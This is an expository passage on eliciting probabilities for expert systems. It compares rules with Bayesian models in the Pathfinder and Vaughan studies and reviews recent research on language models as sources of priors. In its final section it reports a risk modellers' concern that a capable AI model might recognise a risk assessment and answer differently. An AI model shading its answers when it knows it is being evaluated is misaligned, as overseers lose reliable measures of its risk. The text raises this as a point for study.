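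The methods performed similarly when the readings agreed. When they conflicted, even the probability model did slightly worse than a program that always answered "working", which would have been right about 80% of the time. To score 0.31, the EMYCIN systems must have reported a malfunction in roughly four out of five of these cases.

The EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR volunteers judged conflicting readings better than their systems did. During training they were no more likely than the other volunteers to guess "malfunction" in these cases. Vaughan and colleagues think they had trouble finding numbers that worked both when the readings agreed and when they conflicted. This can happen with certainty factors. Suppose a volunteer writes one rule for high temperature and another for high pressure, each with the factor x, and wants the two together to give 0.9. MYCIN's formula requires x + x − x² = 0.9,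 so x is about 0.68. One high reading by itself then gives 0.68, and the program reports a malfunction.

A single rule that requires both readings to be high avoids this, and the volunteers could write one. Every method produced at least one very accurate system. But the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems with explicit rules for conflicting readings were generally less accurate than those that left these cases to the default values.

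Earlier work had pointed to the same weakness. In 1986 Ben Wise compared six methods of reasoning under uncertainty on small and medium-sized rule sets. Most of the methods did well with strong, consistent evidence, but some non-probabilistic ones did no better than guessing when the evidence was weak or conflicting.

Conflicting evidence can also make a probabilistic model sensitive to the exact probabilities it uses. In the apple-tree network, the weather records give a 0.95 probability that the region had damaging cold, but nobody has reported any. The pathologist judged the chance of hearing no reports after such cold to be 0.025, which lowers the probability of cold to 0.33. A chance of 0.1 would lower it only to 0.67.

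The experiment has limits that favour the probability model. The model's four numbers form a complete table for two readings, but such tables soon become impractical with more readings, which is partly why builders had turned to rules. Vaughan and colleagues accept that in complex problems people may be able to express only the simple relations that rules capture, and that the disadvantage of rules might then disappear. The volunteers had also learned their subject from a series of trials on a screen, not from years of practice.

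The groups were also small. In the reported test, EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR did significantly worse on conflicting readings than any method did on consistent ones, but the test didn't directly compare 0.31 with 0.74.

### Pathfinder's changes of method

The Pathfinder team tried several methods with a specialist, Nathwani. Their first version used if-then rules without any numbers. Heckerman and colleagues report that it did not account for uncertainty, which certainty factors might have fixed, and that it went through its rules in a fixed order. Nathwani was frustrated because it kept asking about features that could not help to separate the diseases still under consideration. The team gave up on rules and designed a program that chose its questions based on the current list of likely diseases.

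They still needed a way to combine evidence, and chose a simple form of Dempster-Shafer theory because it seemed to have a better theoretical basis than INTERNIST's scores. For each disease and finding, Nathwani gave a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the finding suggested the disease. The program combined two such numbers, s and t, as

1 − (1 − s) × (1 − t)

which is the formula MYCIN used for supporting evidence.

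Nathwani had also estimated how often each disease produced each finding, and he insisted that these estimates were much more reliable. The team therefore discarded his first set of numbers and used Bayes' theorem to calculate replacements from the frequencies. But they still combined the results with the Dempster-Shafer formula, which can give badly wrong results. Suppose two diseases are equally common, and each of two findings is ten times as frequent in the first disease as in the second. After one finding, the program gives the first disease 0.91 and the second 0.09. After both, it gives them 0.99 and 0.17, which become 0.85 and 0.15 when rescaled to add up to 1. The first disease's score has fallen from 0.91 to 0.85, although both findings support that disease equally strongly, whereas Bayes' theorem would raise it to 0.99.

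The team then noticed that Nathwani's frequencies gave them everything they needed for a simple-Bayes model except the priors, which they set equal. Heckerman (2013) recalls in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, a 1988 workshop paper, that they switched the program to simple Bayes without telling Nathwani. After a few cases, Nathwani asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

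Heckerman then formally compared simple Bayes, the Dempster-Shafer scheme and a scheme close to certainty factors on 24 difficult cases. All three used the same numbers from Nathwani. A junior pathologist listed the features of each case, and Nathwani used the list to give his own probabilities for the diseases. His utilities then determined the reference diagnosis.

| Method | Matched the reference diagnosis |
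|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 of 24 |
| Scheme close to certainty factors | 17 of 24 |
| Dempster-Shafer scheme | 12 of 24 |

By Nathwani's utilities, using the Dempster-Shafer scheme instead of simple Bayes was as bad for a patient as an extra 1 in 100 risk of death. The scheme similar to certainty factors led to diagnoses as good as those of simple Bayes. Nathwani rated its probabilities lower than those of simple Bayes on a scale from 0 to 10, but the evidence for a difference was modest (p = 0.07).

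This scheme multiplies likelihood ratios, so like MYCIN it assumes that findings are independent both when the disease is present and when it is absent. With more than two possible diseases, these two assumptions generally conflict, and Heckerman had to rescale the resulting probabilities to make them add up to 1. He also calculated the ratios from Nathwani's frequencies, because Nathwani found likelihood ratios much harder to judge. The study therefore compares ways of combining the same numbers. It doesn't show how well Pathfinder would have worked with rules that Nathwani had written and adjusted himself.

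The last evaluation did not include rules. Heckerman and Nathwani compared the simple-Bayes version with the version that represents dependencies between features, using 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A community pathologist who had recently trained with him entered the features.

| | Simple-Bayes version | Version with dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference diagnosis | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
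| Nathwani's average rating (0 to 10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Average loss to the patient from a worse diagnosis | 340 micromorts | 16 micromorts |

At Nathwani's price of $20 per micromort, the better version was worth about $6,000 more per patient. Heckerman and Nathwani valued the roughly 40 extra hours of work at $400 an hour and calculated that the extra work would pay for itself after three cases. However, a few cases account for most of the loss, and the difference in losses is less certain (p = 0.08) than the difference in ratings (p = 0.007).

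They also looked at why the ratings improved. Nathwani rated the later version at least a point and a half higher in 12 cases and lower by that much in three. Representing dependencies helped in eight of the 12. In three of those eight, the pathologist had entered features that depended on each other, and in the other five the new structure had let Nathwani give better probabilities. In two cases the improvement came partly from what he had learned since building the first version, which would have improved any kind of program. He had once said that certain clusters of cells never occurred in most diseases, but he kept finding small numbers of them and revised his estimates.

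The main weakness is the reference diagnosis, which again came from Nathwani's probabilities. He had also supplied the program's knowledge, so the test measures how well the program reproduced his judgement. Heckerman and Nathwani conclude that the program was at least as accurate as its expert, because its loss of 16 micromorts was not significantly different from zero. But the expert's loss is zero by definition, and failing to find a significant difference in 53 cases doesn't prove that there is none.

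They didn't use each patient's true disease instead because pathologists who don't specialise in lymph nodes overlook or misread some of the features, and a separate study found that these errors completely hid the difference between the two versions. This matters to a hospital because its own pathologists would be entering the features. Better recognition of what is on the slide might help its patients more than a better model.

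### Were rules cheaper to elicit?

The apple-tree study compared the effort most directly, and the rules took somewhat less. But the rule-based system also did less, because it had no model of the orchardist's costs. Taking into account the price of fungicide and the value of each tree would have required more rules.

For the motorcycles, the rules required a mechanic to give one testing order per symptom, while the probabilistic model required a time and a probability for every part. The five symptoms had 22 possible causes in total, so the model required 44 rough numbers instead of five lists. The rules were quicker to state for the two mechanics who could state them.

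The volunteers needed about as many trials to adjust an EMYCIN system as to adjust a probability model (9.5 and 11.3 on average). PROSPECTOR took more than twice as many trials as linear regression, which needed the fewest. PROSPECTOR's users had to supply 13 numbers on average, compared with three for regression. Once Vaughan and colleagues allowed for how many numbers each method required, the differences in trials were no longer significant. The volunteers rated the methods about equally easy to use, although each volunteer had tried only one.

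In Pathfinder, the kind of number seems to have mattered too. Weighted rules need ratings of how strongly a finding suggests a disease, and Nathwani trusted such ratings less than his frequencies. The simple-Bayes model was easier for him to supply than weighted rules would have been. It took about 48 hours, roughly the time PUFF's specialist spent on 55 rules, though the two fields are too different for a strict comparison.

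Researchers who favoured probability ran the apple-tree, motorcycle and Pathfinder studies, and they may have been better at eliciting probabilities than rules. The Pathfinder team stopped using rules during the project's first year, so nobody knows how well a rule-based version would have performed if it had received the same 85 hours of work as the final network.

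## Data and language models as sources of the numbers

Nathwani revised some of Pathfinder's probabilities by judgement as he saw more cases. If a builder has recorded cases, a formula can be used to make such revisions. A builder who has few cases and no specialist to consult can now ask a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, the questions a specialist would have answered.

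### An expert's number as imaginary cases

To combine an expert's probability with data, the builder treats it as a summary of cases the expert has already seen. Suppose a surgeon says that 20% of operations of some kind lead to a complication, and holds this opinion as firmly as if it rested on 10 operations. Those 10 imaginary operations include 2 complications. The hospital then records 40 real operations, 12 of them with complications. The new probability is

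(2 + 12) / (10 + 40) = 0.28

which lies between the surgeon's 0.20 and the recorded 0.30. For a variable with several values, let qᵢ be the expert's probability for value i, cᵢ the number of recorded cases with that value, and α the weight of the expert's opinion, counted in cases. The updated probability is

pᵢ = (α × qᵢ + cᵢ) / (α + Σ cⱼ)

The 0.28 estimate has a weight of 50 cases, so the next batch of records can update it in the same way. The table shows how much the choice of weight changes the estimate when 30% of the recorded operations have complications.

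| Weight of the surgeon's 0.20 | After 40 operations | After 400 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 cases | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 100 cases | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 cases | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Statisticians call α the equivalent sample size. *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013), which dates from the mid-1990s, interprets it as the number of cases the expert has seen since knowing nothing about the subject. An elicitor can find it by asking about hypothetical samples, or work it out from a range. If the surgeon says 20%, give or take s (one standard deviation), the weight is

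α = 0.2 × 0.8 / s² − 1

A range of ten percentage points either way makes the expert's opinion worth 15 cases, and a range of five points makes it worth 63. An overconfident expert, whose range is too narrow, therefore gets too much weight. With 63 imaginary cases, the hospital's 12 complications in 40 operations would move the surgeon's estimate only to 0.24.

Three paediatric cardiologists supplied nearly 1,000 probabilities for a network on congenital heart disease. They gave them as ranges, which made this kind of conversion possible. Records of 200 babies later showed that the judgements were generally reliable but tended to be too extreme.

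In a network, each row of each table needs its own weight. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020) derives all of them from a single figure for the whole network by multiplying it by the prior probability of each combination of values. If the expert's knowledge is worth 1,000 cases, a row for a combination of parent values found in 20% of patients gets 200 of them, and a row for a combination found in 0.2% gets two. *A Characterization of the Dirichlet Distribution with Application to Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) calls this quite restrictive. A specialist who sees the hardest cases from other hospitals may know exactly what a rare disease looks like but have little idea how common it is, and one figure can't represent both levels of knowledge. The paper suggests instead asking the expert to imagine a whole database, which may contain incomplete cases.

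The formula always produces a number, even when the expert's estimate is far from the recorded rate. A surgeon whose estimate of 0.20 is given the weight of 100 cases should expect about 8 complications in 40 operations, give or take 3. If 24 occur, the formula gives 0.31, which fits neither the estimate nor the records. The surgeon and the hospital have probably counted different things, for instance because the hospital's definition of a complication includes minor fevers. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) presents diagnostics for finding such conflicts in a network, so that someone can investigate them before combining the numbers.

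### What records cannot supply

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that counting gives zero divided by zero for any combination of parents' values that no recorded patient has, so a network whose nodes have many parents needs priors. Suppose a finding has ten possible causes, each present in 5% of patients independently of the others. About one patient in 11,500 will have a particular three of those causes and no others. If the records contain no such patient, the formula returns the expert's number unchanged. Data therefore correct the probabilities for common combinations, which experts see tested every week, but not for the rare ones that experts have had the least chance to learn.

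*LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (Langseth, Hellton and Hammer, 2026) explains why a model built from one hospital's records can fail at another hospital, even if the first has plenty of data. Some relationships in the records hold everywhere and others come from local patients or habits, and the two can't be distinguished from the records alone. Testing the model on held-back cases doesn't help, because those cases come from the same hospital.

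The records contain no utilities. They can show how often a complication occurs but not how bad it is for the patient, and recording four thousand operations instead of forty would not change that.

### Asking a language model

Researchers who use language models in place of experts usually follow four steps.

1. They write a prompt that defines the quantity and its units, and often assign the model a role, such as radiation oncologist.
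2. They ask for a distribution and not just a best guess.
3. They often repeat the question. They may use the same prompt, reworded prompts, different models, or a panel of simulated experts with different backgrounds.
4. A program combines the answers into one distribution and uses it as a prior.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, tried two ways of asking for the distribution. They prompted the model either to pick a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and state its parameters, or to give five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. The choice made little difference to the results. For a proportion, a beta distribution can be read directly as a count of imaginary cases. One with parameters 2 and 8 represents the surgeon's opinion, with 2 complications in 10 operations.

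The prompts are written to prevent mistakes that a human elicitor would also watch for. They instruct the model to describe its uncertainty about a population average, not the spread among individuals. They also warn that the first parameter of a lognormal distribution is the logarithm of the median, so entering 30 for a price of $30 gives a median of about $10 trillion. The smallest model in the study, Llama 3 8B, got units wrong so often that its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the other models'.

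### Filling the tables of a network

Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, tested eight models on 80 published networks in fields from healthcare to finance. They gave each model the graph and a description of every variable, and asked for each row of each probability table. They asked either for the whole row at once or for each value separately, in which case a program rescaled the answers to add up to one. Asking for values separately gave better tables with seven of the eight models.

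They then compared the results with the published tables. Most models did better than a baseline of equal probabilities in every row, the usual starting point when no information is available. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than ordinary models from the same developers.

The answers worked best as priors. Nafar and colleagues combined them with simulated cases using the formula for imaginary cases. Three cases with GPT-4o's priors gave tables closer to the published ones than 30 cases without a prior. The priors still helped with 1,000 cases, because unusual combinations of parent values had few cases or none. With 10,000 cases, counting alone worked best.

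They also tested on real data whether networks sorted cases into the right categories. On nine datasets, with graphs that a program had learned from the data, priors raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70 (1 is perfect) when only ten cases were available to fill the tables. With all the training data, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.72, which could be chance.

Equal probabilities are a weak baseline, and Nafar and colleagues don't think that beating them qualifies a model for medicine or industrial safety. Their networks are also public, so the models may have been trained on the papers the tables came from. The study took every graph as given, whereas *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) also has language models draw the graph, for a network on sleep, health and lifestyle.

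### Ranges that miss

Leakage of this kind is hard to avoid, because anything with a known answer may be in the training text. Renda and colleagues avoided it by calculating new statistics from large datasets, using randomly chosen conditions. One question asks for the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a stated range. Nobody is likely to have published that figure, but a model trained on medical text has relevant information for estimating it.

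They asked 178 such questions and compared each prior with an estimate from a few real cases drawn at random. On average, the models' priors were about as accurate as an estimate from five cases. The table shows how often the prior from one model, o4-mini, was closer to the truth than the estimate from real cases.

| Comparison | Job advertisements | Company finance | Health survey |
|---|---|---|---|
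| Prior alone against 5 cases | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| Prior alone against 30 cases | 9% | 51% | 38% |
| Prior plus 5 cases against 5 cases | 71% | 70% | 70% |
| Prior plus 30 cases against 30 cases | 71% | 82% | 50% |

Five cases are easy to collect for job advertisements but may be impossible to collect for a rare cancer, so a prior of this quality is much more useful in some fields than in others. But to give the prior the right weight, a program needs a range that reflects how uncertain the prior is.

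Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness, and requested a 95% range for each answer. The ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), a test of numerical estimation, 99% ranges contained the true value about 65% of the time. That is close to the Harvard students' result on their first attempt at 98% ranges, though the questions were different.

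Larger models did better in Hobor and colleagues' tests. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value in 43% of cases, compared with 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger models released since then may give better ranges. Giving a model more time to reason had no consistent effect on its accuracy or on how often its ranges contained the true value. In a small trial, web search made the answers worse overall, most of all for the models that were already accurate.

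Some of the errors were in the same direction. On questions about the American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. In a network, errors like these would add up instead of cancelling out.

Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. They set aside 30% of the questions and measured how far each answer was from the truth, in multiples of the width of its range. They then widened the remaining ranges to match. For example, if 95% of the answers to the set-aside questions miss by no more than three widths, an answer of 20% with a range of 18% to 22% becomes 20% plus or minus 12 points. The corrected ranges contained the truth close to 95% of the time in most groups. The method needs questions with known answers that resemble the real ones, like the seed questions in Cooke's classical model, and it does not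 change the best guess.

### When a model's prior improves a small study

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) audits the use of regression priors elicited from language models. In a regression on house prices, each feature of a house has a coefficient that measures how much the price changes with that feature when the others stay the same. Twenty sales are too few to estimate eight coefficients well, so statisticians usually pull each estimate towards zero. An elicited prior pulls each estimate towards the language model's guess instead.

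Zou and Liu compared the two on prediction error after 20 training cases, using the best conventional method for each dataset. The prior for New York came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the others from Claude Opus 4.7.

| Data | Conventional method | With the elicited prior | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
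| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

The New York sales took place in May and June 2026, after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised them. The gain in New York shrank to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100. The bad result for California came from a few extreme cases, and without them the elicited prior was the best.

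To see what the answers depended on, Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the description of the data. Claude Opus 4.7 then returned a prior centred on zero every time, with the same width for each coefficient. When they forbade zeros, Gemini guessed the direction of the effects correctly about half the time, which is no better than chance. So whatever the prior adds comes from the names.

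A language model can use variable names to recall published results as well as to reason, so they also made up three problems from engineering and economics whose coefficients nobody had published. The elicited priors had the right direction for every real effect and gave zero to every irrelevant variable, but the effect sizes were inaccurate.

Finally, they tested the elicited prior on 18 other public datasets, chosen by a fixed rule. It clearly helped on six, by 2% to 7%, and did serious harm on four, by 9% to 57%. Two of those four were artificial datasets whose descriptions had nothing to do with how the numbers were generated. It is safer to use the data to decide how much to trust the prior, which in the formula for imaginary cases means using the data to choose α. In a test with random coefficients, where the prior was bound to be wrong, this cut the damage by about three quarters.

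Langseth and colleagues tested elicited priors on patients, houses and workers unlike those in the training data. The priors improved predictions on four of five datasets, by up to 7.9%. Shuffled priors, which kept the right sizes but attached them to the wrong features, did not help as much. On three of the datasets, however, the elicited priors helped just as much with data like the training data. They mostly made up for a small sample, and clearly helped the model transfer to a new population on only one dataset.

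Memorizing published figures is less of a problem when a language model supplies numbers than when it is being tested. A model that recalls a figure correctly is as useful as an expert who has read it. But recall does harm if the builder then updates the prior with the study the figure came from, because the update counts those cases twice.

Evans, Felland and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses*, elicited priors from language models to analyze the survival times of 28 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Eight had received standard radiotherapy and 20 had received fewer, larger doses. The priors were for the hazard ratio, which is the death rate with the larger doses divided by the death rate with standard radiotherapy. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each reviewed the published trials and proposed a prior, and a radiation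 oncologist judged all three sensible. The work took minutes, whereas Evans and colleagues expect that interviewing specialists would take weeks.

They report that the three priors led to almost the same result, but the priors do not imply this. A vague prior gives a hazard ratio of 2.76, with a 95% range of about 1 to 10, so the patients' data alone provide little information. The last column is an approximate calculation that weights the data and the prior by their precision.

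| Source of the prior | Prior estimate (95% range) | Reported result | Result by Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 (0.85 to 2.77) | 2.74 | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 1.10 (0.77 to 1.57) | 2.68 | 1.2 |
| Grok | 1.07 (0.89 to 1.28) | 2.71 | 1.1 |

Grok's prior is so narrow that data from 28 patients could hardly move it. With this prior, the probability that the larger doses were worse should also have fallen from 0.97 to about 0.84. The software probably didn't apply the priors as intended. Evans and colleagues conclude that priors from chatbots are preferable to expert elicitation, but their results show only that chatbots can quickly produce priors that one specialist finds reasonable.

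### Many answers, one opinion

Repeated answers from language models tend to have similar errors, so 20 answers don't amount to 20 independent opinions. Zou and Liu found that averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, whether the answers came from the same prompt, reworded prompts or models from different companies.

If the errors of K equally good answers all have correlation ρ with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

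K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. Twenty answers with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.05. (Even a correlation of 0.3 would reduce them to three.) Suppose that one answer of 0.20 deserves the weight of 5 cases. A program that adds up 20 answers as if they were independent gives them the weight of 100, and the hospital's 12 complications in 40 operations then produce 0.23 instead of 0.29.

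Much of the shared error came from answering a different question. The regression needs the effect of an extra bedroom in a house of the same size, which may be close to zero. The models' answers instead reflected the fact that houses with more bedrooms cost more because they tend to be larger. When Zou and Liu removed this error from the answers for California, the correlation between models fell from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78. Neither rewording the question nor adjusting the answers afterwards fixed the problem. Most of these results come from one small model, and nobody has yet measured how far the errors of the strongest models agree.

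The same problem affects methods that set a prior's width from the spread of repeated answers, as Langseth and colleagues did. If the answers all share the same error, they lie close together, and the resulting prior is narrow and wrong.

### A simulated panel

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) simulated a Delphi panel using five copies of a language model, which played experts such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. Each gave an estimate with a range and reasons. Another copy acted as mediator and summarised the arguments without saying who made them, and the five then answered again.

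Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel's accuracy in a single round without the mediator. The panel predicted how often AI agents succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tests. They hid one result at a time and showed the panel all the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other results. When they also hid the names of the agents and the tests, the estimates no longer followed the true success rates, so this panel too depended on the names. The panel had a great deal of closely related data, which a builder who needs an expert usually lacks. Even so, the individual ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time.

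They then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated the chance that someone could develop malware with the help of AI models of increasing ability. The simulated panel using GPT-5.1 differed from the first human panel by 5 percentage points on average, and the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The simulated panels' median estimate of the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea level in 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimetres, and the human median was 120.

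The written reasons helped to explain one disagreement. A ransomware study had asked how much victims pay. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. Most of the simulated experts started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all victims, but the question was about the amount paid by those who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz stated this explicitly, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median. A human elicitor would say that the original question failed the clairvoyant test, and rerunning the panel was much cheaper than calling people back.

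Giving the simulated experts different backgrounds added little variety to their estimates. In the ransomware study, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, and the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between characters fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from differences between models, because agreement in the final round is not very informative.

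### One sentence from an expert

A language model can also turn what a human expert says into numbers. Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, applied this to a search problem in neuroscience. The aim was to find the electrode on a rat's motor cortex that produces the strongest response in a given leg muscle, in as few attempts as possible. A standard program chooses each attempt from the results so far. In their version, a language model first translates a description of where good sites are likely to be into a fixed vocabulary, and a second program converts this into a score π between 0 and 1 for every site. The search then multiplies its own rating of each site by

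(1 − t) + t × π

where t is the trust placed in the description. If t is 0.6, a site that the description rules out keeps 40% of its rating, so good results nearby can still bring the search back to it.

They compared descriptions from different sources on 40 tasks, using recordings from six rats. A search that used the language model's own knowledge did no better than one without any prior. With one informative sentence from a human expert, the search needed less than half as many attempts to reach the ordinary search's final level. Detailed data from earlier experiments had a similar effect. The subject is specialised, and the model evidently lacked knowledge that the expert could state in a sentence. In other tests, a deliberately misleading description slowed the search at first, but the search then largely recovered.

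Language models can also do part of the elicitor's job, such as preparing the questions. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) compares questions written by a model with questions written by people and finds them broadly comparable. But in at least one question, about potential business partners, the model's general wording left out something a specialist would have included. An expert who only answers the questions may never notice the omission, so the method requires an expert to review the questions first.

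### How risk modellers weigh the two

The choice between human and simulated experts matters most where there are almost no data. Twenty-two experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance met in 2026 to discuss how to estimate the risks of advanced AI systems, such as their use in cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports their views on the options.

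The participants considered human specialists the most valid source but a scarce one, because few people understand both attacks and AI well enough to estimate how much an AI system would help an attacker. Skilled general forecasters are easier to find, but the participants were unsure whether their skill would extend to such technical questions.

Some participants were wary of simulated experts because little evidence supports them. Others wanted to test them seriously because they are inexpensive and there are few alternatives. Comparing them with human panels is of limited use, since the panels disagree among themselves. Jackson and colleagues raise a further problem specific to this subject, which is that the estimating model is the same kind of system as the one whose risk is being assessed. A more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and answer differently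 as a result.

Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to trust simulated experts less than human ones, even where their estimates are equally accurate. A regulator can ask a human specialist to defend a number in public. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour having language models supply estimates through a structured process and people check them.
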